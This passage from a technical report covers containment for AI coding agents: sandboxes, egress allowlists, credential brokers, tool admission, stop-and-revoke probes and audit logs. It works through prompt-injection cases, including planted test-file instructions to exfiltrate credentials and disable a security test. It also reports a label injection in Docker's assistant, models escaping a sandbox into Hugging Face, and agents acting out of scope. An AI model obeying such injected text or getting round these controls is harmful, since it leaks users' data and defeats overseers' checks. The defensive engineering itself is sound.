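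Anthropic's fix for the Cowork leak fits this argument less well, because the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic put it there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. A hijacked agent with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. A company building its own system should probably put the proxy on the host, outside the virtual machine, where it can identify which machine sent a request.

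### Admitting tools

> An agent may load only approved tools, in the exact version that someone has reviewed. If a tool changes, the platform must block it until its owner has reviewed the change.

Software normally reaches a company's machines through an installation that someone can check. Familusi and colleagues note that an agent's skill may become active as soon as someone copies a text file into the right folder. The check therefore has to happen when the agent loads the skill. Uchibeke cites Cisco research that found more than 824 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public registry, about 20% of the total.

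The inventory entry for each tool should record its owner, source, exact version, permissions, network destinations and expected effect, and which agents may use it. A digest, a fingerprint calculated from the tool's contents, is the safer way to record the version because any change to the tool changes the digest. A version label is not exact enough, because a publisher may be able to attach it to different contents. For example, Docker's built-in agents have come from kits labelled `latest` since version 0.51.0.

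A company can't pin the version of a tool that runs on someone else's server. Anthropic warns that such a tool can change at any time after approval, and recommends first testing any tool from outside Anthropic's reviewed directory with fake data. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that was read-only when the company approved it but can write after an update. The company's gateway should block the new action until the owner has reviewed it.

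The software that launches the tools needs the same care. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's MCP Gateway, which starts tools supplied as container images. A malicious label on an image could add options to the start command that gave the tool full administrator access to the host's files. The gateway should have taken those options from the company's inventory.

#### An approved connector can deliver hostile data

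Reviewing a connector's code doesn't make the data it delivers trustworthy. Anthropic's example is a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file into the model's context.

The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon. An attacker could publish a container image with instructions hidden in a descriptive label. When a user asked about the image, the assistant read the label and passed the instructions to the MCP Gateway, which ran them with the user's permissions. Docker fixed the flaw in November 2025. An inventory of approved components would not have prevented this attack, because both the assistant and the gateway were genuine Docker software.

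Internal data can also contain malicious prompts. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, employees shared the prompt that had worked on the company's Slack, until someone remembered that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

#### Limiting individual calls

A sandbox that allows access to an approved payment service lets through fraudulent refunds as well as correct ones. Uchibeke proposes checking every tool call against a fixed policy before the harness executes it. The policy can cap each payment and the daily total, and the harness blocks the call if the policy service is unavailable. The check takes about 53 milliseconds.

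Uchibeke's company, APort, sells this kind of authorisation, and tested it by offering attackers a bounty of $5,000. Under a permissive policy, attackers talked the model into breaking the rules 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. A fixed rule against a payment will refuse it however often someone asks, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. A policy that refused everything would also have stopped every attempt, so a buyer should ask how much legitimate work the policy allows.

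Like other checks in the harness, this one doesn't cover scripts the agent starts, so it suits calls that can only go through the harness. The payment service should also enforce the refund agent's limits.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three elements of the lethal trifecta. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted input, and the agent follows them by collecting sensitive data and sending it out through the external connection. Removing any one of the three elements prevents this kind of theft.

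- *Without untrusted input*, nobody outside can give the agent instructions. This might work for a payroll agent that reads only fixed fields from one database. It is difficult for most others, because documents, emails and even internal chats can contain text from an attacker.
- *Without sensitive data*, a hijacked agent has nothing worth stealing. An agent that researches competitors on the open web can work in an empty sandbox with no access to company files.
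- *Without outside communication*, the data can't leave. An agent that analyses customer complaints can write its report to an internal folder and have no internet access at all.

The parser agent can't fully give up any of the three. It reads files that outsiders may have written, works with the company's sensitive source code, and needs to reach three outside destinations. But its egress rules can limit it to channels that an attacker can't read, such as a pull request in a private repository. If the repository were public, an attacker could read any data the agent put in the pull request.

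The three elements may also be spread across several agents. One agent might summarise customer emails in a shared folder, and another might read those summaries, look up customer records and send messages. Neither has all three elements, but an instruction in an email could end up in the first agent's summary and make the second leak the records. Anthropic warns organisations against trusting text more because one of their own agents wrote it.

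Breaking the path prevents data theft, but a hijacked agent needs no outside connection to delete a database.

### A capability profile for the parser agent

The profile below puts these rules together. The 60-minute limit is only an example.

| Item | What the profile permits |
|---|---|
| Files | Read and write one new copy of the parser repository, with only the latest commit. Read system files and project configuration. |
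| Destinations | Download from the company's package mirror. Contact the parser repository on the code host. Contact the model provider. Look up these three names and no others. |
| Credentials | One token to push a branch and open a draft pull request, and one session token for the model. The proxy attaches both outside the sandbox and removes any other credential from requests. |
| Tools | A file editor, a shell, a test runner and a pull-request tool, each with a recorded digest. |
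| Time | 60 minutes. The platform then ends the run, and both tokens expire. |

The profile leaves out older commits because deleted secrets remain in a repository's history. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a repository and let an attack agent examine it. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including an Amazon key that the next commit had removed.

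#### One injection attempt

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a test file for the agent to send out the developer's cloud credentials and the source code by any available route, install a package and disable a security test. The agent reads the file while looking for the bug, and the model follows the instructions.

| What the hijacked agent tries | Result | Control that stops it |
|---|---|---|
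| Read the cloud credentials in the home folder | The sandbox has no such file | File limits |
| Install the attacker's package | The mirror does not offer it | Company package mirror |
| Send the source code to the attacker's website | The proxy refuses the connection | Default-deny egress |
| Hide the code in name lookups | The DNS server refuses the names | DNS limits |
| Push the code to the attacker's repository on the approved code host, using a key from the planted text | The proxy refuses the repository and removes the key | Rule for one repository and one token |
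| Find the agent's own token and copy it into the pull request | The sandbox does not contain the token | Credential broker |
| Disable the security test and propose the change | The agent opens the pull request | None in the sandbox |

The attacker fooled the model completely but got only one misleading pull request. To catch it, a colleague still has to notice the missing test, or a repository rule has to reject any change that removes a test. OpenAI relies on such rules in its version of the example.

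To steal the source code, the attacker would have needed a flaw in the sandbox, the proxy or the broker. The Docker and Anthropic cases show that such flaws exist, but finding one takes more skill than writing text that persuades an agent.

### Stopping a run and revoking its access

> A named person must be able to stop all of an agent's runs and, separately, revoke all the access those runs have. Each action must take effect within a stated time.

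OpenAI treats ending an agent's process and revoking its credentials as two operations. Ending the process can leave credentials valid, as with the refund agent, and revoking a token can leave the agent running and able to do anything that doesn't require it. Docker's setting for connecting a sandboxed agent to the Chrome browser is a practical example. Switching it off blocks new connections, but users must also end existing browser sessions to cut off current access.

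Familusi and colleagues propose that the responder first block new work, then end current runs and revoke their credentials and sessions, including any access passed to other agents. If a particular tool caused the problem, the company also blocks that tool for every other agent that uses it. For a less urgent problem, the responder can reduce the agent's permissions and let it continue.

The time limit should depend on how much harm the agent could do in the meantime. The refund agent from the tiering example can pay 30 refunds an hour of €200 each, or €6,000 an hour. If the company can accept a loss of at most €1,000, both operations must take effect within 10 minutes.

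Stolen credentials may leave less time than that. Help Net Security reports that, in a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's agent searched public code for secrets and found one that gave it access to a company's cloud account. The agent began copying data from the company's key store five minutes after it started the search.

Some services accept a token until it expires, even if someone has revoked it, so the token's lifetime determines how long revocation takes to work. If the refund agent's payment service works this way, a 60-minute token would allow up to €6,000 in wrong refunds after the alarm, so the agent's tokens should last no more than 10 minutes.

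## Testing whether the controls are enforced

Suppose the parser agent's capability profile allows it to contact three destinations. A reviewer who wants to know whether this control works has to ask three separate questions:

- *Has someone configured it?* A settings file lists the three destinations.
- *Does the platform enforce it?* A request to a fourth destination fails, whichever program sends it.
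- *Does it limit the harm?* An attacker who hijacks the agent can't get the source code out through the three permitted destinations.

A control can be enforced correctly and still fail to prevent a leak. In the Claude Cowork leak, the proxy enforced its allowlist correctly, but the files left through an Anthropic domain that was on the list. A control that is configured but not enforced is harder to notice, because the settings file looks right.

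### How a policy can fail silently

GitHub lets a company control its Copilot coding agent through a central file called `managed-settings.json`. The file can, for example, require commands to run in a sandbox or stop users from turning off approval prompts. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the settings whenever a user signs in and refreshes them every hour.

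On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for this file. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by a consultancy that sells AI projects, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A missing comma could therefore leave developers without the policy, and they would have no reason to complain because their agents would keep working.

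A validator finds mistakes in the file, but a correct file can also fail to take effect:

- Some companies distribute the file to their machines themselves. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that the policy does not restrict a machine that never receives it.
- The various Copilot programs support different settings, as GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* shows. A rule that works on the command line may do nothing in another program.
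- Teams can replace some company-wide defaults with their own. According to GitHub (2026), a developer who belongs to several teams gets the least restrictive of their values for each such setting.
- A session may be older than the policy. Anthropic says a Claude Code session left open for weeks can lag behind a change.

Whether controls are enforced also depends on the harness. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, developers can run the Claude or Codex harness instead of Copilot's. VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* says that neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code disables both by default when such settings apply. If an administrator re-enables either harness, its sessions run without the managed sandbox.

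It is safer to stop work when the policy is in doubt. If the setting that disables Copilot's bypass mode contains a value the command-line program doesn't recognise, the program disables bypass mode anyway. GitHub also offers a setting that makes Copilot download the current policy at every start. If the download fails, the command-line program restricts the affected operations instead of using an old copy. With this setting, developers need a network connection to start work.

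### Five harmless probes

VS Code advises administrators to try a harmless operation that the policy should block, and to check what actually ran as well as the agent's reply. A reviewer can do this for the parser agent with decoys, in a test copy of the deployment that uses the same template and profile:

1. Create a fake credential that contains a unique string, a small test tool, and a test server that the company owns but the profile does not list.
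2. Write each attempt to cross a boundary as a fixed script for the agent to run. If the reviewer merely asks the agent to read a forbidden file, the model may refuse, which reveals nothing about the sandbox.
3. Pair each forbidden action with a similar permitted one. If the network happens to be down, every forbidden request will fail and the test will seem to pass.
4. Record the program, account, harness, machine and profile version.

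| Probe | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Create an empty file in the developer's home folder | No file appears on the host | Error message, the sandbox's record of the refusal, listing of the host folder |
| Contact the unlisted test server, by web request and by name lookup | The proxy refuses the request, and the DNS server refuses the name | Both refusals, and server logs with no entry for this run |
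| Read the fake credential in the home folder | The script cannot open the file | Error message, and a search of logs and outgoing traffic that does not find the unique string |
| Change the test tool but keep its name and version label | The platform blocks the tool until its owner has reviewed the change | Old and new digests, record of the block, the owner's decision |
| Order a test run to stop and, separately, revoke a run's access | Each order takes effect within the stated time | Time of each order, the run's last action, first refused use of its token |

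In a microVM, the *write* probe's script may create a file that exists only in the microVM's temporary storage. This is harmless if the file does not appear on the host and is gone when the next run starts. The reviewer should repeat the probe through a hook and a local MCP server.

For the *network* probe, an ordinary company computer must be able to reach the test server. Otherwise, an empty server log is not evidence that the control blocked the connection. In a variation that tests whether the control limits harm, the script contacts an approved service with the key of a second test account and tries to upload a dummy file. If the upload succeeds, the deployment has the same weakness Cowork had.

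A decoy can reveal leaks that the agent never mentions. In *AI Agent Governance* (2026), Roy and Narang describe how a researcher called Cereblab planted fake secrets in a repository and recorded the traffic of xAI's coding tool Grok Build. The secrets appeared unmasked in a background upload. With a 12 GB repository, the tool uploaded about 5.1 GiB before the recording stopped. In a follow-up, it also uploaded files the researcher had told the agent not to read. The researcher says the tool stopped uploading whole repositories on 13 July 2026, after a server-side change. Roy and Narang wrote their article for Docker, which sells network controls for agents, but the recording is good evidence that instructions to a model don't control the software around it.

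A reviewer should therefore also plant a decoy inside the repository. The agent may read this one, so its string may appear in requests to the model provider, but it should not appear anywhere else.

In the *changed tool* probe, the tool keeps its name because some allowlists check only the name. VS Code warns that a rule based on an MCP server's name does not verify which command runs, where it connects or who published it.

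For the *stop* probe, a test agent can send the time to a test service every second, using a short-lived token. The last entry shows when the agent stopped. Before stopping the agent, the reviewer should also queue another job, then check that it never starts. To test revocation, the reviewer leaves a second run going and notes when the service starts refusing its token. If the refund agent's limit is 10 minutes, a token that still works after 12 minutes is a failure, even if the process stopped immediately.

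Convective recommends running such attempts from a script after every change, because a tool update can quietly switch off a rule that worked at setup.

### What two penetration tests found

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary products in 2025. One product was an assistant that analyses bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The other was a platform on which users build their own chatbot agents. The testers ran their own code on the servers behind both.

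| Control | GitHub assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | A list of allowed commands, which the testers got around | None for Python code |
| Isolation | The container could reach internal systems, including stored copies of other repositories | The container could reach sensitive resources on its host |
| Egress control | Agent code could contact an outside server | No limit on outgoing connections |
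| Clean environment | No finding reported | The container held certificates and the addresses of internal services |
| Disposal after use | No finding reported | Data from earlier sessions remained, so one user might see another's |

The *network* probe would have exposed the missing egress control in both products without any attack. Safeguards in the model made little difference. On the agent-building platform, the model labelled a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run their own tools without involving the model.

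The testers then asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The assistant's team said that a user who tags a bug report for the agent consents to everything the agent then does. But the agent reads the report's raw text, which can contain instructions that GitHub's page does not display, so the user may not know what they are agreeing to. The developers had also trusted their existing cloud infrastructure, which had previously hosted ordinary applications. Its monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address.

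Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent deployment:

- sandboxing, with strict limits on network access and no leftover secrets
- access rules that consider the user, the task and the sensitivity of the data, since a fixed role is too broad for an agent
- checks on everything that enters or leaves the agent
- logs and monitoring designed for agents

The checks on inputs and outputs are the hardest of these to include in a containment baseline, because they partly depend on recognising malicious instructions. The other three are controls a reviewer can test.

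The paper covers only two unnamed products, so it can't show how common these gaps are. It also doesn't measure how well its recommended controls work. It is mainly useful to a reviewer because it shows that the experienced developers who built both systems still assumed protections that nobody had tested.

### What the logs must record

The IBM testers found that the logs did not always include the agent's steps, such as which tool it called and what the tool returned. Without those records, an investigator could see that a server had opened a connection but not why. OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect, and the right-hand column applies that list to the network probe.

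| Minimum field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it, and the task | The reviewer, parser agent, run 318, containment test |
| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content removed | Profile version 7, and a reference to the probe script |
| Tool action and destination | Shell command, request to the test server |
| Required approvals and enforcement decisions | No approval requested; the proxy refused an unlisted destination |
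| Result and actual effect | Connection failed, no data sent |
| Link to other security records | Run 318 also appears in the proxy's log |

A baseline should add two log fields. The first records whether the sandbox started, which the policy clause already requires. The second identifies which credential the broker or proxy attached, without recording the credential itself. In the Docker flaw described above, the logs did not identify the attached credential.

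If a log records the decision and the effect in separate fields, an investigator can tell a blocked attempt from a completed theft. The two need different responses, and a log that contains only "request to test server" could result from either.

By default, GitHub leaves the user's account name, the commands and the tools' output out of the telemetry that companies can collect from Copilot, unless an administrator includes them. A company that only switches telemetry on may learn that Copilot blocked something, but not whose session it was. GitHub lets administrators record names without the content of the work. This seems a good starting point, because full content can include source code and secrets such as passwords, which would make the log worth stealing.

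### Why isolation can blind endpoint monitoring

Endpoint detection software uses information from the operating system of an employee's computer to monitor which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. It cannot monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine.

A virtual machine keeps its own list of processes, so the host's operating system and the detection software can detect only the one large program that runs the virtual machine. If the parser agent searched a virtual machine for passwords, the software would detect nothing unusual. Security teams at companies evaluating Cowork ran into this and asked Anthropic why they couldn't see inside the virtual machine.

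The event logs that Anthropic offers as a partial remedy use OpenTelemetry, a common format that other security tools can read. The lack of live monitoring may still be a serious problem for a company whose compliance rules require such monitoring on every computer, and Anthropic advises others building such a product to discuss this with customers early.

A company can regain some live visibility at the virtual machine's boundary by putting the proxy, the credential broker and the shared folder on the host, where software can monitor them. That software would miss the search for passwords inside the virtual machine but could detect an attempt to send them out. Detection software inside the virtual machine would pick up more, but a hijacked agent with administrator rights there might be able to switch it off.

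An operating-system sandbox has the opposite trade-off. The host can monitor the agent's processes, but they share the host's kernel. Monitoring also needs suitable alarm rules, as the IBM tests showed. A useful rule would raise an alarm at any attempt to contact a destination outside the agent's profile, even if the request comes from a trusted server.

### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

A buyer comparing sandboxes may want something shorter than test records. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each separately. The website georgebuilds, which apparently belongs to the taxonomy's author, explains the two scores it uses.

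*Strength* measures how hard a layer is to bypass:

- 0: no control
- 1: a control that a program can simply ignore
- 2: a control enforced by software
- 3: a control enforced by the kernel, which the program cannot undo
- 4: the thing to attack does not exist inside the sandbox

*Granularity* measures how finely an operator can set the control. A score of 0 means no control, 1 means an on-off switch, 2 means a list of what to allow or block, and 3 means separate rules for each resource. A third dimension, portability, is only a record of which systems the product runs on.

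The sandbox in the next table is invented.

| Layer | Set-up | Strength | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | MicroVM | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Resource limits | Kernel limits on memory, processor and processes | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Filesystem | Only a copy of the repository exists inside | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Network | A setting inside the sandbox asks programs to use a proxy with an allowlist | 1 | 2 |
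| 5. Credentials | A broker outside attaches one token for each service | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Actions | A gateway blocks listed tool calls | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Logs | The host records every run | 2 | 1 |

The invented sandbox's strengths add up to 4 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 20 out of 28, while a plainer sandbox with a 2 in every layer would reach only 14. But hostile code in the invented sandbox can ignore the proxy setting and send the source code anywhere, which the plainer one is at least designed to prevent. The allowlist's granularity of 2 makes the network layer look better than it is, because a detailed list is useless if programs don't have to follow it.

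The taxonomy avoids this mistake by reporting the scores side by side as a "fingerprint" and setting thresholds for particular threats. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* gives the threshold for data theft as a score of at least 2 on each of the filesystem, network and credential layers. The invented sandbox fails because it scores 1 on one of these layers, whatever its other scores.

The article's writer is the chief executive of Coder, which sells sandboxes, and argues that recent escapes reflect badly built sandboxes. That conclusion serves the company's commercial interest, but the writer is fairly candid about the taxonomy's limits. The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from documentation alone, and supplies a test program that buyers can use to check the scores.

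Buyers can also combine products and take the highest score in each layer. If the invented sandbox ran behind a host firewall that dropped all traffic bypassing the proxy, its network strength would rise to 2 or 3. This works only if both products cover the same processes. For example, a firewall around the microVM does not restrict an MCP server that runs outside it.

Even a layer that scores 2 may not stop a capable attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on the two companies' disclosures, a TechRadar article estimates a score of 2 for the network layer, which was a single proxy that failed because of a previously unknown flaw. The article estimates 0 or 1 for the credential layer and finds too little information to score some of the others.

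The taxonomy also has no layer for what happens after containment fails. It scores whether logs exist and resist tampering, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person or whether anyone can stop the agent, so a product with an excellent fingerprint could still fail the *stop* probe.

### What a passed test proves

An auditor who sees the parser agent pass all five probes can conclude that the tested version blocked those attempts, by those routes, on that machine and date. This is far better evidence than a settings file, but it does not extend to another harness or a cloud session, where a different program, or none, may enforce the rules.

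The auditor also cannot conclude that an attacker would fail. The probes only test whether the boundary blocks direct attempts to cross it, while an attacker may look for a flaw in the proxy or misuse a permitted service. The auditor learns much more by running the same script from a hook, an MCP server and a remote machine than by repeating it a hundred times in one place. A high-tier agent probably warrants a penetration test as well.

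A deployment can also correctly enforce the wrong policy. Eykholt and colleagues make this point about OpenClaw, which applies rules at several levels in a complicated order of precedence. A user may write a rule that doesn't do what he intended, and an audit can miss the error because the software follows the rule exactly. The auditor therefore needs the owner's description of the task as well as the profile.

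The auditor has to check the logs to find out whether everyday runs also used the sandbox. If a share *q* of all runs lacked a sandbox, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs would all have one is about (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 60 runs and a share of 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 clean runs make a failure rate of 5% or more unlikely. But if only 1% of runs lacked a sandbox, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 55% of the time, and a company with 10,000 runs a month would have 100 uncontained ones.

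Since the policy clause requires a record of every run, the auditor can search all 10,000 records for runs where the sandbox did not start, and use the sample to check that the records are accurate. Neither the search nor the sample will include runs that left no record, so the auditor should also compare the run log with the code host's list of pull requests opened by agents. A careful finding might read: "On 3 December, profile version 7 blocked all five probes from the shell, a hook and a local MCP server. We did not test cloud sessions."

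## Getting teams to adopt the baseline

A baseline only helps if people run their agents inside it. The most direct evidence on how many do comes from *SideKernel*, an October 2026 paper by Dimitrios Prasakis of Georgia Tech, who surveyed agent users and then built a sandbox to address their complaints. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in an isolated environment, 7 (10.3%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) never had. Those 35 could give several reasons:

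| Reason for never using a sandbox | Respondents, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Knew of no good options | 11 |
| Benefit did not seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The coding agent's built-in sandbox was enough | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Most of these people had never thought about sandboxes, so one that is on by default would protect them without any persuasion. Former users are harder to win back, since six of the seven said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common difficulties were rebuilding their usual set-up inside the sandbox (8 people), getting local network connections to work (8) and sharing files with the rest of the computer (7).

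Prasakis calls his results anecdotal. He recruited people through his own professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He therefore thinks real adoption is probably well below 38%. But that figure may also be too low, because seven people who said they had "never" used a sandbox relied on the one built into their coding agent. If those built-in sandboxes were switched on, the share of sandbox users would be 33 of 68, or 49%.

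Two other independent sources give a rough check. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 53% restricted their agents' access in some way and 20% logged or audited what the agents did. These restrictions can be much weaker than a sandbox. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found that only 31, under 1%, declared permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that define automated jobs on GitHub. The paper calls its detection method fragile, and developers may keep their limits elsewhere, but few projects seem to write such rules unprompted.

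Surveys of whole companies mostly involve vendors, and the figures they publish tend to concern oversight more than sandboxes:

- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action. The survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, and the security vendor Illumio commented on it.
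- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, covers a survey of 202 enterprise leaders for Cequence, another security vendor. Only about a third gave agents the least access they needed.
- ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey of more than 380 professionals by Salt Labs, part of a company that sells agent security. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved in production.

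All three vendors benefit if companies feel unprepared. None of these figures gives the share of company agents that run in a sandbox, so an organisation has to measure its own share.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions, and a team may think this makes a sandbox unnecessary. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since most requests may have been harmless. But approval fatigue can still develop, because someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

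Developers describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true figures are probably worse.

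The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that a company shouldn't rely on awareness training to make approvals safe. In the survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who did not (43%). Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The study can't establish a cause.

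### When a tighter boundary means fewer interruptions

Permission prompts fell by 84% after Claude Code introduced its sandbox. At that rate, a developer who used to get 50 prompts a day would now get 8. Developers no longer have to approve actions that the sandbox makes safe enough. For example, the parser agent can freely edit its copy of the repository and run the tests, and needs permission only for anything outside its profile.

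Developers also seem to welcome sandboxes. Of those who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more willing to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment. This willingness makes a silent sandbox failure more dangerous, and some of the people interviewed also paid less attention when they believed a sandbox was protecting them. Developers should therefore always be able to see whether the sandbox is running.

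A tighter boundary causes more interruptions when it blocks ordinary work. Suppose the parser's tests need a database that runs on the developer's laptop, outside the sandbox. Every test run then fails or triggers a permission request. Huszcza warns that developers may not only click "Always allow" but also widen the agent's access to files or even turn the sandbox off. Each change solves an immediate problem, but eventually the agent can reach everything the developer can.

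A team can find out which of these is happening by counting, for each developer, the prompts and the sandbox's refusals of legitimate actions. If prompts fall while refusals stay rare, the boundary fits the work. If refusals rise, the platform team should correct the profile before developers start working around the sandbox.

### Five steps from pilot to refusal

A company that switches on every control at once will immediately block a lot of legitimate work. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, which carries a security vendor's sponsor message, the lawyer Andrew Tannenbaum recommends starting with lower-risk uses and expanding gradually. The steps below apply that advice to a containment baseline, using example time limits and percentages.

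| Step | What changes | Move on when | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot | About 30 developers from different teams work in the sandbox | They can do two weeks of normal work in it, and the enforcement tests pass | They keep a second agent outside the sandbox for "real" work |
| 2. Log-only | The platform records what the rules would refuse, but allows it | The platform team could answer every wrong refusal within a working day | The list of new destinations is still growing after four weeks |
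| 3. Default on | Every new session starts in the sandbox, and a developer who switches it off must give a reason | 90% of runs stay in the sandbox, and each common reason for leaving has a fix | One team switches it off every day |
| 4. Central settings | Users can add restrictions but cannot remove any | Run records show the current profile on every managed machine for 30 days | Some machines never receive the settings, or developers move to another harness |
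| 5. Refusal | An agent with neither a sandbox nor an exception cannot start or obtain credentials | This is the final state | Developers use personal accounts or copy tokens by hand |

The pilot should include people who give agents different amounts of autonomy. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. A pilot of cautious volunteers from the security team would therefore be a poor guide to colleagues who let an agent run all afternoon. The pilot should also include people who depend on local databases, unusual build tools or large shared folders, because sandboxes cause difficulties with these.

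The **log-only** step shows how much work the rules would disrupt. If each of 1,000 developers met one wrong refusal a week, the platform team would face 200 requests every working day. The rules block nothing during this step, so it needs an end date, and agents with access to production or payments should skip it. The platform team must also review the log before turning the recorded destinations into an allowlist, because if an attacker hijacked an agent during this step, the log will also contain the attacker's address. Some controls, such as keeping the developer's home folder out of a microVM, have no log-only form, so a team has to try them in the pilot.

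Once the sandbox is on by default, developers who had never considered one get it automatically. The reasons people give for switching it off are the most useful result of this step. If 40 developers switch it off because they can't reach a local database, scolding them won't help, but the platform team has a single problem to fix.

**Central settings** are necessary because users are not very good at writing their own limits. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either asking them about each action or having a model review it. Project files are also a poor place for the rules, since 58% of the agent configuration files examined in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* had never changed after their first version.

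**Refusal** must not begin until the exception process works. A developer whose agent stops at 4 p.m. before a release will find some way to finish, so the company should make the approved way the quickest.

### Laptops or managed workspaces

A company can enforce the baseline on each developer's laptop, or move the agents to machines it controls. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a reference design for the second option. The laptop serves as a screen and keyboard for a virtual machine elsewhere, where the agents do all their work. NVIDIA builds the design in two phases.

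*Phase I* secures the area around the virtual machine:

1. Each user gets their own virtual machine, built from an approved image.
2. Users can enter only through the company's single sign-on, in short sessions.
3. The network blocks every destination that the company has not approved.
4. A person must approve any action that changes a company system, such as merging code.
5. A central log records activity in the workspaces.

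*Phase II* adds controls inside the virtual machine. The agent runs in a sandbox that checks each action, and the company distributes the rules in digitally signed files so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. A proxy holds the passwords and keys. Before every action, the platform verifies that the rules are active.

Phase I alone would not meet the baseline in this report. It has no credential proxy, so a hijacked agent could use any key that a developer had left in the workspace, at least against approved destinations. It also relies heavily on human approval, and reviewers get fatigued. A company that stops after Phase I benefits from moving the agent away from the laptop's files, but it hasn't yet contained the agent in its new environment.

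| | Laptop | Managed workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machine | The developer, to a large extent | The platform team |
| Personal files and saved logins nearby | Usually many | None, unless someone copies them in |
| Local databases, devices and programs | Available, though often awkward to reach from a sandbox | Someone has to recreate or connect them |
| Monitoring | The host's security software may not see inside a virtual machine | The company installs its security software inside the virtual machine |
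| Stopping an agent | The command must reach the laptop | The platform stops the virtual machine and ends the session |
| Main cost | Supporting many different set-ups | Running and maintaining a virtual machine for every user |

The workspace's advantage over a laptop is largest when an attacker gains full control of the operating system. On a laptop, that attacker controls the developer's whole machine. In the reference design, NVIDIA still expects the company to be able to detect unusual traffic by monitoring from outside the virtual machine, stop it with a kill switch, revoke the user's login and rebuild the machine from a clean image. In Phase II, the company can also keep the credential proxy outside the virtual machine, where the attacker can't read its secrets.

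NVIDIA allows approved kinds of unattended agent in the workspace but not on a laptop, and it separates permission to use them from ordinary developer access. It also requires a company to publish a data classification policy before turning on autonomous agents, because nobody can set sensible limits without knowing which data is sensitive. These are good rules for any baseline. NVIDIA has an interest in companies building such platforms, because it sells the optional network processors that the design mentions. Companies may not need to buy a platform. In IT Brew's article, the Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says an organisation can build a sandbox from familiar controls such as firewall rules and separate network segments.

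A mixture seems best for most companies. Developers can run supervised agents on their laptops in an operating-system sandbox, while unattended agents run in managed workspaces. A company that already gives its developers virtual machines has less reason to keep any agents on laptops.

### A public example on developers' own machines

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a laptop configuration in enough detail to copy. Magpie is an open-source framework whose agents may read reports of security flaws that are not yet public. Its Claude Code settings are split between two files. One, in the repository, sets a common minimum, which includes the sandbox and lists of actions that the agent may never take or must ask about first. The other is local and holds whatever differs between machines. Commands in the sandbox can read only listed items in the home folder, such as development tools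 and caches.

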